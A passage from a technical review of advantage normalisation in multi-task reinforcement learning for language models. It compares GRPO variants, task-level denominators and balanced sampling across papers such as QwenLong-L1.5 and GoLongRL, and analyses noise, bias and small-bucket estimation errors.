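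*QwenLong-L1.5* uses no such penalty, and its experiment separates the steps better. The team trained four versions of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, and tested them on six long-document benchmarks. The last three versions use the balanced sampler, which draws equally from five types of task, and differ only in the spread used in the denominator.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Balanced, prompt spread | Balanced, batch spread | Balanced, task spread |
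|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocMath (calculations from financial reports) | 61.25 | 59.38 | 62.00 | 61.25 |
| LongBench-V2 (multiple choice) | 44.33 | 42.94 | 45.53 | 43.54 |
| Frames (combining facts from Wikipedia) | 67.11 | 66.87 | 65.78 | 67.48 |
| MRCR (finding one of several similar passages in a conversation) | 40.90 | 51.66 | 48.43 | 53.23 |
| CorpusQA (reasoning over many documents) | 58.75 | 56.25 | 60.31 | 60.94 |
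| LongBench-V1 (five sets of questions) | 64.10 | 64.10 | 62.70 | 65.30 |
| *Average* | 56.07 | 56.86 | 57.45 | 58.62 |
| *Average without MRCR* | 59.11 | 57.91 | 59.26 | 59.70 |

Balanced sampling raised the average by 0.79 points, entirely because of MRCR, which rose by almost 11 points. No other benchmark improved, and four of the five got worse. The sampler may simply have given the model more practice at tasks like MRCR, since dialogue memory now supplied a fifth of every batch.

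With the same sampler, dividing by the spread of rewards within the task rather than within the prompt added 1.76 points, and all six scores rose. This is the experiment's best evidence for a task-level denominator, but much of the gain only recovered what balanced sampling had lost. The final version beat plain GRPO by 12.3 points on MRCR but by only 0.6 points on average across the other five benchmarks.

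The improvement could come from smaller updates, since the task's spread is usually larger than the prompt's, or from the change in the tasks' relative weights. Dividing by the batch spread helps separate these explanations, because it also uses a large denominator but leaves the relative weights alone. It gained 0.59 points over the prompt's spread. Using a separate denominator for each task added another 1.17 points, and reweighting could explain only this second gain. The second gain depends heavily on MRCR, without which it shrinks to 0.44 points, and the batch spread did better on DocMath and LongBench-V2.

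The training curves also differed. With plain GRPO, the entropy of the policy (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token) rose quickly. Balanced sampling steadied the entropy, but responses still grew much longer. Adding the task's spread kept both entropy and response length under control, while rewards grew about as fast as with GRPO. A steadier run can be useful even when the final scores are close, because developers can continue it for longer.

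### Changing several things at once

How much task normalisation helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments depends on how one reads their ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Their full system had an average success rate of 65.0% on five agent tasks. The rate was 60.7% in a row marked as lacking cross-policy sampling, in which older copies of the model choose some of the actions, and 59.4% in the next row, marked as lacking task normalisation. Normalisation adds 5.6 points if each row removes only one part from the full system, but 1.3 points if the second row removes both.

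The individual scores support the smaller number. Success on knowledge-graph questions fell from 67.7% to 55.7% in one row and 54.7% in the other, and success on operating-system tasks fell from 45.1% to 39.7% and 38.0%. Such similar drops would be a coincidence if the two changes were unrelated, but they are expected if the last row lacks both parts. Removing normalisation would then have mainly affected online shopping, where success fell from 54.5% to 50.6%, and raised success on databases by a point.

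Differences in units can't explain the effect in either case. Zhang and colleagues gave all five tasks a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty of −0.2 for trajectories that ran too long. They used GRPO with 8 trajectories per prompt, on tasks that differ in difficulty and trajectory length. They report that without normalisation the model learned the tasks at different rates, and that its success on household chores fluctuated during training.

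*GoLongRL* compares GRPO with its full method on the same base model and benchmarks as *QwenLong-L1.5*, but with its own data. Training used 8,000 examples, a batch size of 128 and 16 responses per prompt. The average score was 62.2 with GRPO and 63.0 with the full method. CorpusQA improved by 4.5 points and MRCR fell by 2.0, while the average over the five benchmarks other than CorpusQA was almost unchanged. The full method adds difficulty weights to the task-level denominator, and no run uses the denominator alone, so the 0.8-point gain can't be attributed to either part.

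The two projects' results on MRCR disagree. In the other team's experiment, MRCR rose more than any other benchmark, and it also improved when rewards were normalised by the task's spread instead of the prompt's. CorpusQA scores rose in both projects, but the gain did not extend to longer documents. On a million-token version of CorpusQA, the full *GoLongRL* method scored 4.6, GRPO 5.5 and the untrained model 5.8. GRPO also scored higher than the full method on both versions of MRCR beyond 128,000 tokens.

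*GoLongRL* claims consistent gains at two model sizes in its introduction, but it tests the new method only on the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained with ordinary GRPO. The choice of data mattered far more than the new method. When the small model was trained with GRPO, its average score was 6.1 points higher with the *GoLongRL* data than with the *QwenLong-L1.5* data.

Xu and colleagues trained the same small model on eight datasets, with 128 prompts per batch and 8 responses to each. For most datasets, the reward is the share of words from the reference answer that appear in the response. For the other two, another language model judges the responses. After 50 steps, the version with balanced sampling and task-level normalisation averaged 57.58 on seven benchmarks. Removing both lowered the average to 56.05, and all seven scores fell, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

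This result is useful because it comes from a team with no stake in the normalisation method. But the experiment can't show which of the two parts helped, and in *QwenLong-L1.5* balanced sampling alone had a large effect on one benchmark. The comparison also stops at step 50, when the model still had about 3 points to gain, since the same recipe reached 60.63 in the main experiment. The difference at that point may reflect faster learning, and a longer run without task balancing might have caught up or fallen further behind.

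Hu and colleagues' model beats their own GRPO run on all nine of their image question-answering benchmarks, by 2.2 points on average. Their method converts rewards to ranks, but it also rewards responses whose length suits the task and penalises entropy outside a chosen range, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranks. The largest gain was 5 points on reading charts, where the target length could matter a lot.

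Hu and colleagues' ordinary GRPO run started from the same base model that Feng and colleagues used and trained on a filtered subset of Feng and colleagues' data. It averaged 71.2 on the nine benchmarks, compared with 69.3 for the finished EMA-GRPO model. This doesn't count against EMA-GRPO, because the two projects differ in too many other ways. For example, Hu and colleagues left out the stage with worked examples. But differences in the rest of the training setup can clearly affect scores more than the choice of denominator does.

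### Are the gains larger than the noise?

Testing a model twice doesn't give exactly the same score, and training it twice doesn't give exactly the same model. The published results contain a rough measure of the first kind of noise. *GoLongRL* followed the test procedure of *QwenLong-L1.5*, and both teams tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking before training it:

| | DocMath | LongBench-V2 | Frames | MRCR | CorpusQA | LongBench-V1 | Average |
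|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *QwenLong-L1.5* | 59.0 | 41.4 | 62.9 | 39.9 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| *GoLongRL* | 61.0 | 40.2 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 49.9 | 64.0 | 53.0 |

The root mean square difference between the two sets of scores is 1.3 points. If the differences are independent, an unchanged model's average over six benchmarks would typically differ by $1.3/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.5$ points between two tests. The 0.8-point gain in *GoLongRL* is not much larger than that, while the 1.76-point gain from using the task's spread in *QwenLong-L1.5* is well above it.

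Noise from training is harder to estimate, because it takes several runs that differ only in their random samples. Zhang and colleagues do give error ranges, but these come from testing one trained model four times. A few other results suggest that the noise could reach a point or more:

- In another experiment in *QwenLong-L1.5*, which ignored some of the negative advantages, the average fell from 56.7 at step 30 to 55.5 at step 40. The report blames a collapse in entropy, so this wasn't pure chance. Still, the choice of when to stop made as much difference as the choice between the batch's spread and the task's.
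- Xu and colleagues scored 56.9 when they trained on reasoning problems only and 56.0 when they added questions that require combining evidence. With retrieval tasks added as well, the score was 57.6. There may be a real interaction between the datasets, but random variation would produce the same pattern.
- The 14-billion-parameter model from Zhang and colleagues has an average of 67.7% in their main results and 65.0% in the ablation. Its success rate on databases differs by 8 points.

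The number of runs needed to detect a gain depends on its size. Suppose that the average score varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. With $n$ runs for each method, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/n}$. A gain of 1.76 points is then more than twice its standard error with three runs per method, while a gain of 0.8 points would need thirteen. The 3.5 points that Feng and colleagues gained over GRPO would be about two and a half standard errors even with one run per method. They report that the complete training process took about ten days on 32 GPUs, so it's understandable that nobody repeats such runs a dozen times.

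All six comparisons favour normalisation, but this count is weaker evidence than it appears because a new method that loses to GRPO rarely becomes the centre of a paper. If normalisation had no effect, six positive results out of six would occur by chance only once in 64 attempts, assuming that teams would have published the method even if it had lost.

Teams also tend to tune their own method more than the baseline. *GoLongRL*, for instance, tried four values of a smoothing constant and adopted the one with the best benchmark average. Even if all four values were equally good, the best of four runs would on average score one standard deviation above the mean. If the standard deviation between training runs is 0.8 points, this selection alone could produce the entire gain over a single GRPO run.

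### Larger effects in games

The gains from normalising scores were much larger in video games. In Atari games with clipped rewards, PopArt nearly doubled the median score. Hessel and colleagues also tested it on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. The average score there rose from about 60% to about 73%, on a scale where 100% is human performance.

A 2026 test used Catch, a simple game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. When the experimenters multiplied the rewards by 1,000, A2C, a standard algorithm with a value network, scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. PopArt brought no benefit at the original scale or when the rewards were a thousand times smaller. The test shows that normalisation protects an algorithm against very large rewards, but it had only one task, so it doesn't show whether normalisation balances tasks.

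GRPO already corrects for differences in reward scale. If a grader multiplies all its scores by 1,000, the deviations from the prompt's mean and the prompt's standard deviation both grow by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. A task-level denominator therefore has to improve on a baseline that already solves the problem on which PopArt made its largest gains. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages would grow by a factor of 1,000, so someone training on rewards of very different sizes has a stronger reason to add a task-level denominator to Dr. GRPO than to GRPO.

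### Does equal scale lead to equal progress?

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Findings of EACL 2026) finds that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others, but that these tasks do not gain more from training. It also finds that differences in rewards or advantages do not explain the differences in gradient size. These findings cast doubt on both assumptions behind the usual argument for equalising advantages, which are that tasks with larger advantages produce larger gradients, and that tasks with larger gradients learn more at the expense of the others.

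This is surprising, because a simple calculation predicts that large gradients bring large gains. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the average reward $J_k$ on task $k$, and suppose that the algorithm takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the sum of all the tasks' gradients. The reward on task $k$ then changes by about

$$\Delta J_k \approx \eta\, g_k \cdot \sum_j g_j = \eta\Big(\|g_k\|^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} g_k \cdot g_j\Big)$$

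If the tasks don't affect each other, the last sum is zero, and a task with a gradient twice as long gains four times as much.

Noise may explain part of the discrepancy. An algorithm never sees $g_k$ itself, only an estimate $\hat{g}_k$ from $n$ sampled responses. If these are independent and each contribution has a total variance of $V_k$, the expected squared length of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g}_k\|^2 = \|g_k\|^2 + \frac{V_k}{n}$$

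A task can therefore have a large gradient mainly because the gradients from its individual responses point in many different directions, in which case the gradient's length is a poor predictor of how much the task will improve. Effects between tasks are another possible explanation, since a task with a small gradient can still improve from training on similar tasks.

The finding means that buckets with equal advantages after normalisation can't be expected to have equal gradients. If the imbalance comes from the gradients of the log-probabilities, for instance because one task's responses are longer or less predictable, normalisation doesn't remove it. A developer who wants gradients of equal size would have to measure and rescale them directly. Even that might not balance learning across tasks if larger gradients don't bring larger gains.

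Differences in advantage size between tasks still matter when they are large enough. Without any division, multiplying one task's rewards by 1,000 multiplies its gradient by 1,000. The finding is more relevant to mixtures where the rewards are already roughly comparable, as in most of the language-model experiments above. For those mixtures, the argument about gradient sizes is too weak to show that bucket normalisation should help, so the case for it depends on the benchmark results.

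#### Weighting tasks by how well they are doing

If the aim is balanced performance, an algorithm can pursue it more directly. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) adjusts task weights during training to raise performance on the worst task. This gives very different weights from dividing by each task's spread. For example, if three tasks have 0/1 rewards and success rates of 5%, 50% and 95%, dividing by each task's pooled spread gives them weights of 4.6, 2.0 and 4.6. The task the policy has nearly mastered then counts as much as the one it nearly always fails. An algorithm that tries to raise the lowest success rate would shift weight towards the task at 5%.

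Such an algorithm has to identify the worst task, which again raises the problem of comparing scores from different graders. Even with the same grader, the task with the lowest score may have little room to improve, and giving it extra weight would reduce the influence of tasks that could still improve. Worst-task weighting is therefore easiest to justify when success rates can be compared across tasks and the developer cares most about the weakest one.

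*Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization* argues that putting all tasks on an equal scale ignores differences in their learning progress. For example, the z-score that Zhang and colleagues use gives every task's token-level advantages a variance of 1, whether the policy is improving quickly on the task or has stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues normalise to even out such differences, but from a pacing perspective the differences help show where further training would be useful.

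## What goes wrong when buckets are small or uneven?

A bucket's mean and standard deviation are estimates that are close to the true values when the bucket holds hundreds of responses. If it holds only a handful, they can shrink a task's updates, change its weight at random from step to step, or leave it without any learning signal. In an uneven mixture, this happens mostly to the rare tasks.

### A reward that is part of its own baseline

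Suppose that a pool contains $n$ rewards and the algorithm subtracts their mean from each one. The mean includes $R_i$ itself. Separating it from the other rewards gives

$$R_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j = \frac{n-1}{n}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\right)$$

The expression in brackets compares response $i$ with the average of the others. That average doesn't depend on response $i$, so it is a valid baseline, and the bracketed expression alone would give the correct expected gradient. The factor in front shrinks the gradient by half at $n = 2$ but by only 2% at $n = 64$.

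The factor does little harm in prompt groups because they are usually all the same size, but buckets vary in size. When each prompt has one response and the baseline is the bucket mean, a response in a bucket of 2 has about half as much effect on the policy update as one in a bucket of 64. This weighting is unintended and easy to miss because the individual advantages look normal.

Dividing by the bucket's standard deviation adds another error. In *Tracking the Moving Frontier*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the expected z-score of a reward under normally distributed noise. Their result includes the factor $1 - 1/n$, multiplied by a term for the estimated standard deviation. As $n$ grows, the factor approaches 1 and the term approaches a constant, which is why they normalise over the whole batch.

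#### Are hard prompts underestimated?

The same factor explains part of a bias in prompt groups that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. Their result applies to groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. They state that the group mean is unbiased over all groups.

If a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and samples eight responses per group, about 66% of groups contain no right answer and produce no update. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the average success rate is 15%, three times the true rate. A right answer in these groups gets an average advantage of +0.83, but would get +0.95 if the baseline were the true rate. A wrong answer gets −0.15 instead of −0.05. On easy prompts, right answers get too large a reward and wrong answers too small a penalty.

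The apparent bias against hard prompts largely disappears when all groups are counted. The right answer's +0.83 is 7/8 of +0.95. Groups with only wrong answers have zero advantages, and including them brings the average for wrong answers to −0.044, which is 7/8 of −0.05. Under Dr. GRPO, the expected update therefore shrinks to 7/8 of its size at every level of difficulty, and hard prompts lose no influence relative to easy ones. Within mixed groups, GRPO's division doesn't remove the bias. With the true success rate and spread, the right answer would get +4.36, but a z-score over eight rewards can't exceed +2.65.

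Yang and colleagues correct for the bias with a weight called HA-DW. It compares a prompt's success rate with a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy, then enlarges the advantages of right answers on harder prompts and wrong answers on easier ones, and shrinks the rest. In nine comparisons, with three models and three algorithms, average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. With GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, or to 47.8 when a fixed threshold of 0.5 replaced the running estimate. Since the average update under Dr. GRPO has no difficulty bias to correct, these gains may well come from the extra weight on rare outcomes.

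### How large is the error in the spread?

For roughly normal rewards, the standard deviation estimated from $n$ independent samples has a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

The variance has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, and taking the square root halves a small relative error.

| Independent rewards $n$ | Factor $(n-1)/n$ from the mean | Typical error of the standard deviation |
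|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | over 60% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 18% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 128 | 0.99 | 6% |

All responses in a bucket share the same denominator, so an error in it changes the weight of the whole task for that step but not how the responses compare with each other. A task with eight rewards per batch might count 30% too much in one step and 20% too little in the next.

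With 0/1 rewards, the error in the estimated standard deviation depends on the success rate. At a 50% success rate, a sample of 128 gives the standard deviation to within about 1%. At 98%, the typical error is 30%, because the estimate depends on only two or three failures. About 7.5% of such samples contain no failures, which makes the estimated standard deviation zero.

The smallest pools are the worst:

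- With one reward, the advantage is zero.
- With two different rewards, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so only the order survives.
- With a few nearly equal rewards, grader noise becomes a full-sized advantage. Scores of 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299 turn into +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The small constant that prevents division by zero doesn't help if it is something like 0.000001, since the standard deviation here is 0.0008.

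#### Counting responses overstates the sample

Responses to the same prompt share its difficulty, so they carry less information about a bucket than responses to different prompts. Let $\rho$ be the share of the bucket's variance that comes from differences between prompts, $G$ the number of responses per prompt and $N$ the total number of responses. The bucket mean is then only as accurate as a mean of

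$$\frac{N}{1 + (G-1)\rho}$$

independent rewards. In the earlier example with prompts A to D, $\rho$ was about two thirds for summaries and a quarter for mathematics. A *QwenLong-L1.5* bucket holds about 205 responses, 8 for each of 26 prompts. These would count as 36 independent rewards if $\rho$ were two thirds, and as 75 if it were a quarter.

For the standard deviation of roughly normal rewards, $\rho^2$ replaces $\rho$, so the loss is smaller and the same bucket would count as 50 or 143. *GoLongRL* averages within-prompt variances, so differences in difficulty don't add noise to its denominator. But the within-prompt spread can vary a lot between prompts, and then the number of prompts still matters more than the number of responses.

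### A task with 120 examples out of 22,965

In the *GoLongRL* dataset, graded ranking and summarisation have only 120 examples each. A batch of 128 prompts drawn at random contains on average 44 exact-match prompts but only 0.67 ranking prompts. About 51% of batches have no ranking prompt, 34% have exactly one, and 14% have two or more. The experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model used a random subset of 8,000 examples, which would include about 42 from each of these two tasks.

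When a bucket contains one prompt, the task-level denominator equals that prompt's own standard deviation, so the formula gives the GRPO advantage (before the difficulty weight). This happens in 70% of the batches that contain a ranking prompt. The method therefore falls back to GRPO on the tasks with unusual graders, where a task-level denominator would help most. *QwenLong-L1.5*'s formula also reduces to GRPO for single-prompt buckets, but its balanced sampler prevents buckets this small.

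The loss of influence would be greater with one response per prompt and a bucket mean. A bucket with $K$ prompts then contributes in proportion to $K \cdot (K-1)/K = K - 1$, so a bucket with one prompt contributes nothing. Averaged over random batches, the ranking task would have 27% of the influence expected from its share of the data, compared with 98% for exact match.

#### Prompts without a signal

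Prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong give no signal, so they shrink a bucket further. *GoLongRL* reports that 42% of its samples are of these kinds for the smaller model before training, which leaves about 74 useful prompts in a batch of 128. The substring-match task has 360 examples, so 13% of random batches contain none of them. If 42% of the task's prompts also gave no signal, 31% of batches would contain no useful prompt from it.

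The share of prompts that produce no gradient can differ greatly between tasks. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra puzzles (deducing who has which property from clues) and ARC (inferring a rule from examples). This share was much higher for ARC than for the Zebra puzzles, so ARC was underrepresented among the prompts that did produce a gradient.

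Their sampler fixes the proportions after filtering. It first draws a target number of useful prompts for each task, according to the task weights $z_k$. Then it generates responses, discards prompts with identical rewards, and draws more until every task reaches its target or a limit on retries runs out. To avoid many rounds of this, it keeps an estimate $f_k$ of the share of prompts it discards from each task and samples in proportion to

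$$z_k\, m_k, \qquad m_k = \min\left(\frac{1}{1-f_k},\ M\right)$$

where $M$ is a cap. For example, take two tasks with equal weights, where the sampler discards 20% of the prompts from one and 80% from the other. The multipliers are 1.25 and 5, so the sampler draws one prompt from the first task for every four from the second, and the useful prompts come out equal. With a cap of 3, the first round would give 62.5% and 37.5%, and further rounds would have to make up the difference.

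The correction requires more computation. To get 100 useful prompts in this example, the sampler must generate responses to about 313 prompts, compared with 200 if it drew equally from both tasks. The correction also changes what the policy optimises. Without it, the useful prompts would split 80 to 20, so it quadruples the influence of the second task relative to the first. That makes sense if the second task is hard and the policy is just beginning to solve it. If the policy solves most of that task's prompts every time, the sampler devotes a lot of computation to the few that remain, unless something lowers the task's weight, as the adaptive weights in Multi-Task GRPO can do during training.

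In an experiment with nine tasks, the full method's accuracy on the worst task was 16 points higher than GRPO's and 6 points higher than that of DAPO, a variant that also discards prompts without a gradient and draws new ones. These gains came at the setting that favoured weak tasks most, and average accuracy fell as that setting increased. The full method changes both the weights and the sampler, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sampler contributed. Ramesh and colleagues do show that the sampler kept the proportions in the batch close to the intended weights.

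### Buckets that are too broad or mislabelled

Larger buckets give better estimates of reward spread, but a spread pooled over more varied tasks is less useful for normalising. Suppose a "mathematics" bucket contains equal numbers of final-answer problems, with a within-prompt spread of 0.5, and proofs, with a spread of 0.05 because another model grades them on a narrow scale. The root mean square spread is 0.36. Dividing by it gives typical advantages of 1.4 for the problems and 0.14 for the proofs, so normalisation balances mathematics against the other buckets but leaves the ten-to-one ratio within it unchanged.

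A few wrong labels can have a similar effect. Suppose a bucket has nine summarisation prompts with a spread of 0.05 and one mislabelled mathematics prompt with a spread of 0.5. The shared denominator rises from 0.05 to 0.17, so the typical advantage of a summary falls from 1 to 0.3, while that of a mathematics answer is 3. Mislabelling one summarisation prompt as mathematics is less serious, because among many mathematics prompts it barely changes the denominator and only its own advantages shrink. In both cases the advantages keep the correct sign as long as the baseline is the prompt mean.

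When the bucket mean is subtracted from rewards, a wrong category label can also change the sign of an advantage. A summary that scores 0.3 in a mathematics bucket with a mean of 0.5 gets a negative advantage, even if it is the best summary the policy could write. If the label depends only on the prompt, subtracting the wrong mean adds noise to the update without changing its average direction.

HA-DW can have the same problem on a mixture of tasks, and *GoLongRL* criticises it for comparing every prompt with one running accuracy for all tasks. If the policy gets 90% of film reviews right and 15% of open questions, a running accuracy of about 50% marks nearly every review as easy and nearly every question as hard, regardless of how difficult each one is within its task. Zhou and colleagues list the need for clear, predefined labels as a limitation of their method, and note that domains in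 real datasets can be ambiguous or overlap.

### Better estimates from the same data

#### Leave-one-out means

The simplest fix is to subtract the average of the other rewards in the pool, which removes the factor $(n-1)/n$. This gives small buckets full weight if they contain at least two rewards, although their baselines are still noisy. In the one-response setting, it would raise the ranking task's influence from 27% to 49% of its proper level. The rest can't be recovered because about half of the task's prompts are alone in their bucket.

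#### Running averages

Statistics from earlier steps can fill in for missing samples, as in the running standard deviation from Feng and colleagues. For a rare task, however, those samples can be very old. A sample's weight halves after 69 updates. If the algorithm updates the estimate only when the task appears, this takes about 141 steps for the ranking task, or more than two passes through a set of 8,000 prompts with 128 per step. By then the policy may have changed considerably. A faster decay would keep the estimate more current but base it on fewer prompts.

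Yao and colleagues tie the rate of forgetting to how much the policy has changed. Their method uses one response per prompt and tracks the success rate of each prompt with two counts, $a$ for successes and $b$ for failures, which both start at 0.5. After a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, the update is

$$a \leftarrow d\,a + R, \qquad b \leftarrow d\,b + (1-R), \qquad d = 2^{-D_{\text{KL}}/D_{\text{scale}}}$$

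and the estimated success rate is $a/(a+b)$. Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that last answered the prompt, and old counts lose half their weight whenever it reaches $D_{\text{scale}}$. The cost is an extra constant to tune and a record for every prompt, and the method has no history to use on a first visit. The order of the steps also matters. If the first answer to a new prompt is right, subtracting the estimate from before the update gives an advantage of 0.5. Subtracting it after the update gives 0.25, because the reward is then part of its own baseline again.

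#### Shrinkage towards a wider pool

A prompt mean is specific but noisy, while a mean over many prompts is stable but ignores the individual prompt. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, combine them:

$$b = (1-\lambda)\, b_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda\, b_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{v}{v+s}$$

$v$ is the average variance of a prompt mean around its true value, and $s$ is the variance of the true means across prompts. The baseline therefore gives the batch mean more weight when prompts have few responses each or are about equally hard. Both means leave out the response's own reward, and $\lambda$ comes from the other prompts, so the expected gradient stays correct. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives the same kind of compromise by modelling prompts' mean rewards as draws from one shared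 distribution.

In the earlier mathematics bucket, for example, the variance is 0.1875 within prompts and 0.0625 between them. With four responses per prompt, a leave-one-out mean uses three rewards, so $v = 0.1875/3 = 0.0625$ and $\lambda$ is one half. With 16 responses, $v$ is 0.0125 and $\lambda$ falls to 0.17.

Zeng and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with five random seeds for each setting. Their baseline was more accurate than all five alternatives with 2, 4 and 8 responses per prompt, at 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9%. The best alternative for each number of responses was 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. They report that gradient variance during training was 11.2% to 67.1% lower with their baseline than with leave-one-out prompt means.

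The largest of these reductions, 67.1%, is hard to attribute to the baseline alone. With $G$ responses, the error of a leave-one-out mean adds $1/(G-1)$ of the reward variance to the noise. If the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward, even a perfect baseline could remove only $1/G$ of the total noise, which is 25% for four responses and 50% for two. Part of the reduction may have occurred because the two runs reached different policies. Their tests on saved checkpoints are better evidence, because they estimated the true values with many extra samples. In those tests, the shrinkage baseline was closer to the true mean reward and gave gradients closer to the true gradient.

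In a mixture of tasks, shrinking towards the batch mean can backfire. For the four prompts A to D, a single $\lambda$ for the whole batch would be about 0.43, mostly because mathematics is so noisy. The expected baseline for document C would be

$$0.57 \times 0.25 + 0.43 \times 0.40 = 0.31$$

which is higher than its best summary, at 0.30. With separate statistics for the summary bucket, $\lambda$ would be 0.15 and the expected baseline 0.26. Shrinking towards the bucket mean, with a separate $\lambda$ for each bucket, avoids the problem but needs enough prompts in the bucket to estimate $v$ and $s$.

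A developer could treat the standard deviation the same way, by combining the current variance with the task's running average. For instance, if the running average counts as much as four prompts, a lone prompt with a standard deviation of 0.02 in a task that usually has 0.10 would get a denominator of 0.09. A response one standard deviation above the prompt's mean would then get +0.22 instead of +1.

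*GoLongRL* tests a similar compromise, though only for its estimate of prompt difficulty and not for the baseline or the denominator. The threshold that counts a response as a success is a mixture of the prompt's mean and the task's mean:

| Weight on the prompt's mean | Average score | CorpusQA | Average without CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task only) | 61.3 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
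| 0.8 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 61.7 |
| 1 (prompt only) | 61.5 | 65.7 | 60.7 |

The mixtures did better than either extreme, as shrinkage theory would predict, but almost all of the best mixture's advantage over the task-only version comes from one benchmark. Mixing also has no effect on a task with only one prompt in the batch, because the task mean and the prompt mean are then the same.

#### Floors, clipping and merging

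A floor replaces the estimated standard deviation with a minimum value whenever the estimate is lower. With a floor of 0.05, the three scores around 0.300 would get advantages of ±0.02 instead of ±1.22. However, the floor is in units of reward, so a value that suits one grader may be useless for another, and a floor that is too high switches off the normalisation.

Clipping limits the advantages, but it mostly affects rare successes. Suppose a 0/1 task has a 1% success rate and a pooled spread of 0.10. If one of eight responses to a prompt is right, it gets an advantage of +8.8 and the wrong ones get −1.26 each. Clipping at ±5 lowers the right response's advantage to +5 and leaves the others unchanged, which reduces the gap between right and wrong by 38%. The eight advantages then add up to −3.8, so the step tends to make the sampled responses less likely overall.

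Merging two small buckets is worthwhile if their true spreads differ by less than sampling error alone would make their estimates differ. With eight independent rewards in each bucket, the separate standard deviations have errors of about 27%. If the true values are 20% apart and the means are equal, the merged estimate is off by about 10% for each task, and sampling adds an error of 18%. The combined error is about 21%, so merging is more accurate. It would be less accurate if one spread were twice the other. The developer therefore has to know roughly how far apart the spreads are, which takes more data than a single batch provides.

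### More data or more weight for rare tasks

Balanced sampling prevents small buckets, but rare tasks run out of new prompts. If the nine *GoLongRL* tasks shared each batch equally, each would supply about 14 of the 128 prompts. In the time random sampling takes to go through the dataset once, the policy would train on every ranking prompt 21 times but on only a third of the exact-match prompts. It might memorise the ranking examples, and it would miss much of the variety in the exact-match task.

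A sampler could also hold back rare prompts and put them in the same batch. Including eight ranking prompts in every twelfth batch would keep the task's share of the data the same and give a much better estimate of the spread of its rewards. But the policy would go eleven steps without any ranking examples, and the twelfth step would be less typical of the mixture.

A reward weight increases a rare task's influence without repeating its prompts, but it doesn't improve the estimates. Zhou and colleagues tested the logarithmic and inverse weights described earlier, and the square of the logarithmic weight. On the *GoLongRL* data, the inverse weight would make a single ranking prompt count as much as 66 exact-match prompts, more than the 44 exact-match prompts in an average batch. Ranking would have no influence in half of the steps and too much in most of the others. The logarithmic weight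 would make a ranking prompt count about four times as much as an exact-match prompt.

In the experiments, the logarithmic weight had the best average for all three models tested, by 1.0 point over the inverse weight and 1.3 over the squared logarithm. About four fifths of that came from one model, LLaMA3.2-1B. The lead was 0.5 to 0.7 points for the Qwen model with half a billion parameters and only about 0.1 for the one with 1.5 billion. These runs also included a weight for difficulty. With the logarithmic domain weight alone, results were mixed:

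| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Domain weight only | Both weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 46.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 65.0 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA3.2, 1 billion | 26.3 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 |

Dr. GRPO is the better comparison for the domain weight, because neither method divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. The domain weight scored 1.2 points lower than Dr. GRPO on the smallest model and 1.0 point higher on LLaMA.

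Some gains on rare domains came with losses on common ones. When three quarters of the training prompts were open-domain questions, the full method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on film reviews from 57.9% to 82.6%. When three quarters were mathematics, the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 58.9% to 55.2%.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on its Agents-A1 model, balances six domains by averaging the loss within each domain in the batch and then across domains. The loss comes from imitating specialised teacher models, not from rewards, but the same averaging would work for a policy-gradient loss. Every domain present in a batch has equal weight, even if it has only one example. But a domain that appeared in half of the batches would have only about half the influence of one that appeared in all of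 them, and that influence would come from very few examples in each batch.

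## What if buckets are drawn by something other than the kind of task?

Rewards can also differ systematically between responses to the same prompt. Some methods therefore compute separate statistics for trajectories that follow different strategies, for the agents in a team, or for the graders that score one response. Their formulas look like those for task buckets, but they can affect the update very differently if the policy's output determines which bucket a response falls into.

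### By what the model did

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, train a model to answer questions with a search engine. Given the same question, the policy may answer from memory in one trajectory and search three times in another. They sort the trajectories for each prompt into strata, for example by the number of searches, and argue that trajectories from different strata are not comparable. With $\mu_q$ for the prompt mean and $\mu_s$ for the mean of stratum $s$ within that prompt, the centred reward splits into two parts:

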